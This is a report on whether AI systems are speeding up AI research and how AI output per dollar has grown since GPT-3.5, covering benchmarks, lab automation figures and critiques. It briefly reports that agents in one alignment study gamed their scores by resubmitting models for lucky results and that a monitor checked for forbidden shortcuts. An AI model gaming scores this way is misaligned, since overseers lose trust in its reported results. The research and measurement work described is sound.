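# Is AI speeding up its own development, and has AI output per dollar grown linearly or exponentially since GPT-3.5?

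## What the two questions ask and how the answers are measured

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of data to produce text and code. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now also use them to write code, run experiments and check results when developing the next generation. The first question, which is still open, is whether this help is large enough to change the pace of AI progress. The second is whether the useful AI work that a dollar buys since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, has grown by a constant amount each year (linearly) or by a constant factor (exponentially).

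Efficiency links the two questions, because much AI research looks for methods that reach the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations. If AI systems speed up that research, the cost of a given performance should fall faster, and outsiders could see the effect in prices. But faster price declines would not by themselves show that AI is speeding up research, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder. Models can also improve without any gain in efficiency when a company spends more on training them.

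GPT-3.5 is a family of language models that OpenAI finished training in early 2022. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a free chat service that ran on one of them. GPT-3.5 is a convenient baseline because it was widely used, OpenAI sold access to it at published prices, and researchers ran it through many standard tests. Anyone can therefore look for the cheapest later model that performs as well. But its performance is low by 2026 standards, so tracking the price of that performance reveals little about the cost of work that only the newest models can do.

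### How laboratories make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at its date. It starts as a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in trillions of tokens of text from the ones before it. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform.

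The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug. A program, a person or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scarce resource is tasks that can be graded reliably. Much of the compute goes into inference, which means running the model, because it has to make many attempts.

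Most of the computing happens outside the final runs. Researchers train smaller models to compare network designs, data mixtures and grading schemes, and they discard most of the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of any public product. Staff also evaluate candidate models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring, and use the results to plan the next round of experiments.

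AI tools can help at each of these points by writing and debugging training code, filtering or generating data, building and grading tasks for reinforcement learning, launching experiments and summarising the results. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divided this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Anthropic says its model Claude can work on an engineering problem without being told which method to use, and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

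Speeding up one step of a project speeds up the whole project by less. A tool that writes code in a minute does not shorten an experiment that runs on thousands of chips for a week. If coding takes half of a project's time and a tool makes coding ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might improve machines dates from the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*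 (Cunningham, 2026) opens its survey of terms with this passage.

The last step of Good's argument is the weak one. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if another input, such as compute, runs short. Good's premises establish that the machine can do the design work, but not how much improvement each round of that work yields.

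Later writers called the process recursive self-improvement (RSI), but used the term for quite different things. In a 2026 note on the confusion, two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed that everyone takes the term to involve models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback is required.

Some people say AI is speeding up its own development if it contributes to that development at all. The METR note lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among them. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same broad definition and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work. By that standard, the process is at least ten years old. Forethought's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project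 that used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices.

A stricter definition, which the METR researchers attribute to Nathan Lambert, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's essay instead requires full autonomy, meaning a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reached the same view in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the RAND Corporation in October 2026. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

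Recursive self-improvement is happening if the term covers any feedback, but not, on the public record, if it requires full autonomy. The strength of the feedback remains in dispute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its essay, has since used the term in both senses. Cunningham records Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity begins to compound.

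Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems and still see progress slow down because the easy discoveries had already been made. It could also keep people in charge of every decision and speed up a great deal. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stop growing. The condition about outside inputs matters because they are growing fast enough that progress could speed up with little contribution from AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

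### Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

The table compares three quantities that all start at 1. The first gains 1 every year. The second doubles every year. The third grows by a larger factor each year, doubling in the first year, tripling in the second, quadrupling in the third and quintupling in the fourth. The table gives each value and, in brackets, its base-2 logarithm, which is the number of doublings since the start.

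| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1 | 2 (1.0) | 2 (1) | 2 (1.0) |
| 2 | 3 (1.6) | 4 (2) | 6 (2.6) |
| 3 | 4 (2.0) | 8 (3) | 24 (4.6) |
| 4 | 5 (2.3) | 16 (4) | 120 (6.9) |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so a chart with such an axis plots the numbers in brackets. The exponential series doubles every year, so it forms a straight line. If A = A₀bᵗ, then log A = log A₀ + t log b, which is a line with slope log b. The linear series flattens out on the same chart, and the fastest series bends upwards. An acceleration in AI progress would therefore appear as an upward bend in a previously straight line.

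The shapes are hard to tell apart when the record is short. After two years, the values in the table are 3, 4 and 6, which are too close to distinguish with a measurement that might be off by a factor of two.

Most of the cases fit one equation from Forethought, in which the speed at which a capability A grows is a constant k times A raised to some power p: dA/dt = kAᵖ. When p = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. When p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level already reached and growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear and slower than exponential. When p exceeds 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some limit would intervene first. It also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity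 at a finite date. The last column of the table would grow this way if continued by the same rule.

### What a dollar of AI can buy

The simplest measure of AI output per dollar is the number of tokens a dollar buys. Sellers charge by the million tokens, so a price list is enough to calculate it. But this measure counts a token from a weak model the same as one from a strong model.

Measuring the price of a fixed capability deals with that problem. The analyst picks a benchmark score, such as GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge, and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each later date. Buyers who always want the best available model may save little when this price falls.

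Price per completed task is a buyer's total spending divided by the number of tasks finished correctly. It can rise even as the price per token falls, because many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for that reasoning and for failed attempts. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $0.20 and each success $0.40. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds four times in five, so each attempt costs $0.40 and each success $0.50. Tokens per dollar have risen fivefold, but the price per completed task has risen by a quarter. The comparison would be different for harder tasks that the older model could never finish.

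A fourth measure is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Their simple version uses the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. By their figure, that compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Chip prices and profit margins do not affect this measure, so it bears most directly on whether research itself has sped up. It does not cover the compute used to run a model, which is most of what users pay for.

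### How the capabilities index and the time horizon work

Most of these measures require judging whether two models are equally capable or one is better. A single benchmark works only for a while, because strong models soon score close to 100% and their scores no longer distinguish them. Two composite measures are designed to avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

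score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because enough models share some benchmarks, the method can compare an early model with a late one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

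The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that the fit stays equally good if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. The formula also implies that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, about 1.08 for WeirdML and 1.23 for ARC-AGI, so linear growth in the index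 means exponential growth in those odds.

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes these tasks as ranging from one second to 16 hours of human work. METR then ran each AI model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that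 takes a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

Time horizons are measured in minutes of human work, which are easier to grasp than ECI points, and the ratio between two horizons is easy to interpret. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rise with the logarithm of the time horizon, with a correlation that accounts for 85% of the variation.

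In a note on the time horizon's limitations, METR (2026) put the uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and higher for the strongest models, which succeed at most of the tasks in the set. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer screen than for software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's revision of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require the judgement involved in AI research and whose answers no program can check.

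## The case that AI is already speeding up AI development

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI is speeding up their research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. On this view, AI already does much of the work of building AI, each new model does more of it, and nobody has found an obstacle that would stop the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 that the feedback loop had already begun, because AI was writing much of the company's code and so helping to build the next generation of models.

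Almost all the evidence for this view comes from AI companies, which gain commercially when customers and investors believe their models are powerful. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the figures. The companies publish caveats, some of which weaken the headline numbers considerably.

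### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case, a system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. In each round, Google's language model Gemini modifies some of the better candidates from a database. The evaluator scores the new versions, and a selection algorithm picks which programs to build on in the next round. A small, fast version of Gemini proposes many changes, while a larger one proposes fewer but better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive.

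Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one heavily used routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been running for over a year and had freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google also adopted a change AlphaEvolve made to an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

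Gemini therefore helped to make its own training cheaper, which meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement. But the saving was small. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the field gains 1% about every four days. The effect on engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising this kind of routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google has a commercial interest in these claims, since Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other companies and repeats the same savings on its product page.

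AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write an evaluator. Speed and the correctness of a calculation are easy to score automatically, but the value of a research question is not.

### Writing and optimising code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs on its own. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking system misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code.

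The percentage shows who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do or how long people spent checking it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. It also concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude also finds solutions by itself. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little other information. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to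 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task of making some code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The code trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites it, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

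The test starts from the same code each time, so it is good for comparing models. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is probably a better guide to how much a single optimisation can save in a system that a company has already tuned. The test also sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so it does not show whether Claude could have found the right thing to optimise.

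### Choosing the next step in a research project

Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement using 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to the start of the detour and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

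Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, sampling error alone could move either figure about eight percentage points up or down, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than the company's staff. To check its judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the researcher in about 42% of cases, but Anthropic does not report how common each kind is. It presents the result only as an early signal that models are getting better at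 such decisions.

### Agents that carry out whole projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps without waiting for instructions) researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The scoring scale ran from the weak model's performance on its own to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

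Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling performance in roughly a week, while AI agents closed 97%. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power and worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people would work in a 40-hour week. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

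In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could find training methods that correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one kind of behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the results so far, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before testing it. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

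For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would therefore close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the fractions before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

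For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

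The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The ability to make many attempts is also the main advantage of using agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours from one researcher cost $1,200.

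The study also includes a small-scale example of a model helping to build a more capable one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, to improve before it had gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten behaviours in the study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

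Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) because the agents had cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. None of these methods became a reported result. The study provides little evidence about research whose results are hard to score, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Measuring how much of the work AI leads

These projects show what Claude can do when Anthropic sets up a task for it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to measure how much of the company's ordinary AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic went through internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI.

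Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the main levels of AI involvement. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without human involvement, from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use.

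Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The index has no outside check on its ratings. An AI rater could systematically overstate or understate what AI contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but the trend could also be misleading if staff changed what they wrote down as they used more agents.

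The share of the work that Claude leads also does not translate directly into speed. If the percentages measured working time and the 26% that Claude leads took no time, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. Help with the other tasks would add to that, but the index does not measure how much.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026 the company was to have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 a system able to do more of a researcher's job. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines an intern-level assistant as a system that can complete clearly specified research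 tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

The post does not state the success rate that would meet its goal. Most of its evidence is about how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

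Agents can run for a long time without producing anything useful, so an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. eWeek interprets the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has grown a great deal since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

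Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents have become good at solving infrastructure problems, which used to delay research.

OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity. Its agents still need a good deal of steering on longer tasks, and very little of their output is high-level planning. People continue to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

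### Why human judgement might not hold AI back

The main objection is that humans still do the work that matters most. Anthropic's first reply is that most progress in AI does not come from great insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is good at that kind of work. Its second reply is that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, each person can direct far more work than before.

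Anthropic also replies that judgement may be an ordinary skill that models learn late. People once doubted that language models would explain jokes or reason about what others believe, and the models later learned to do both. Anthropic cites the test of choosing the next research step as evidence that something similar is happening with research judgement, but the test covers only single decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen.

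Neither reply settles how much productivity gains speed up progress, and people who hold the view disagree about this. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed at the time. If that gain was fourfold, as a staff survey suggested, the company would need a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research considers this far too high. The paper's author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and understands that the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is around eight.

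The disagreement is mainly about how much experiments and computing power limit research when labour becomes plentiful. In November 2026, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research," he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

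### What supporters of this view expect next

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that in 2027 AI systems could complete tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in time horizons holds. It said the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months, which multiplies it by eight in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, so at that rate a model would reach 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, in early 2027.

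Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because chips or energy run short, or because more training does not produce better judgement. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has stopped improving. In the second, which it considers most likely, AI does most of the development work while people keep choosing the direction and judging the results. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace depends on computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. Anthropic calls this plausible and gives no date, but Amodei wrote early in 2026 that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation on its own.

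OpenAI reported "strong progress" in September towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision rather than fully autonomously. Both companies' leaders have also called for slower development, which would delay these dates. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend the company published its figures. Amodei made a similar appeal six days after OpenAI's post.

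METR's November findings led some observers to expect faster change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the measured acceleration was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He said that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away by a "naive" extrapolation, but that the estimates might be wrong, bottlenecks might appear, or the laboratories might choose to stop. METR estimated the new pace at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, a range wide enough to move any such date considerably.

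## The case that AI still depends on human researchers

Critics of the acceleration view argue that people still choose the problems, judge the results and decide when to abandon an approach, which limits how strong the feedback loop can become. They agree that AI writes a large share of the laboratories' code and handles well-specified engineering, and most of them expect fast progress. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made this case in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He expects superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can generate endless practice problems and check every answer, but he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train open language models, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, also doubt that runaway self-improvement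 will happen soon.

### Research questions without a score to maximise

Anthropic's agents had a number to maximise when they beat human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a target. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on the question and wrote its own paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

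Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

One question was whether a language model's "personas", meaning stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the examples it was given. The detection method had to use something specific to that type of model.

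Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, a separate budget for chips and full internet access. Each agent could also start helper agents and ask several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The team intervened three times: to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

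The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the persona paper's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent behind the alarm paper had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after only a few had failed.

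The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tested and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, often on small or artificial datasets. It still had 110 hours left, but it never changed direction again and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing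 their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

Dishonesty does not explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them.

The agents that beat the best human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study of unwanted behaviours also ran on Opus 4.8, so the model alone cannot explain the difference in results. Those agents received a score after every attempt. An agent working on an open question has to decide for itself what would count as progress, and the two agents in the shadow evaluation did this badly.

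The team gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether a different model and agent software would do better. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on exploring hypotheses, leaving little to test the best one properly. It found real data that had shifted over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

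Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement was not imminent. However, they have released the full reviews, and the criticisms are specific enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. The result could soon be out of date, because stronger models such as Anthropic's Opus 5 have appeared since the main runs. The team plans to test them on a larger set of papers.

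Even if the result holds for newer models, AI could still speed up research considerably, because a laboratory does not have to hand over whole projects. A researcher could have checked on the persona agent after five hours and sent it back to explore, and the agent would still have done all the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might speed up research without mastering open-ended questions. They also point out that reliable AI reviewers could help to train better research agents. Their study cannot show whether AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

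### How long OpenAI's agents work without help

When coding agents succeeded at tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of cases, according to OpenAI's September 2026 post on research acceleration. The data covered tasks that researchers gave the agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded and whether a person had to intervene, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

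Naam focused on the shortest tasks, those that would take a person less than 15 minutes, on which OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. He estimates that unaided success falls to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, both for the whole period and for July alone. OpenAI says success rates generally rose over those months, but those rates may include tasks that researchers helped with.

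Naam compares the 15 minutes with an estimated 80% time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. He extrapolated the four-hour figure from the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, but concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The two figures measure different things. METR's benchmark uses self-contained tasks with complete instructions, and mostly scores them automatically. A researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge about the project, and the researcher may change the goal halfway through. METR also timed people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. Researchers may also step in to save time or add a requirement, which nobody does in METR's tests, so an intervention does not prove that the agent would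 have failed.

The 15-minute figure is also sensitive to small errors, because even in the easiest group, unaided success was only six percentage points above the 80% threshold. If the classifier had misjudged a few tasks in every hundred, the estimated horizon could be much longer or shorter. The seven months also cover several generations of models.

Naam is nevertheless probably right that benchmarks overstate how well agents do in practice. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the ag
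 solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

But agents can save a lot of time even if they need help. Someone who corrects an agent twice during a six-hour task may still save most of a day. Anthropic's automation index also shows AI helping extensively without being fully autonomous. In another of the notes, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic plausibly means that its researchers are more than twice as productive. The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown was talking about his own company's product, but the comparison is useful because interns also need supervision and laboratories still find them worth hiring.

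### What a research dollar buys from people and from agents

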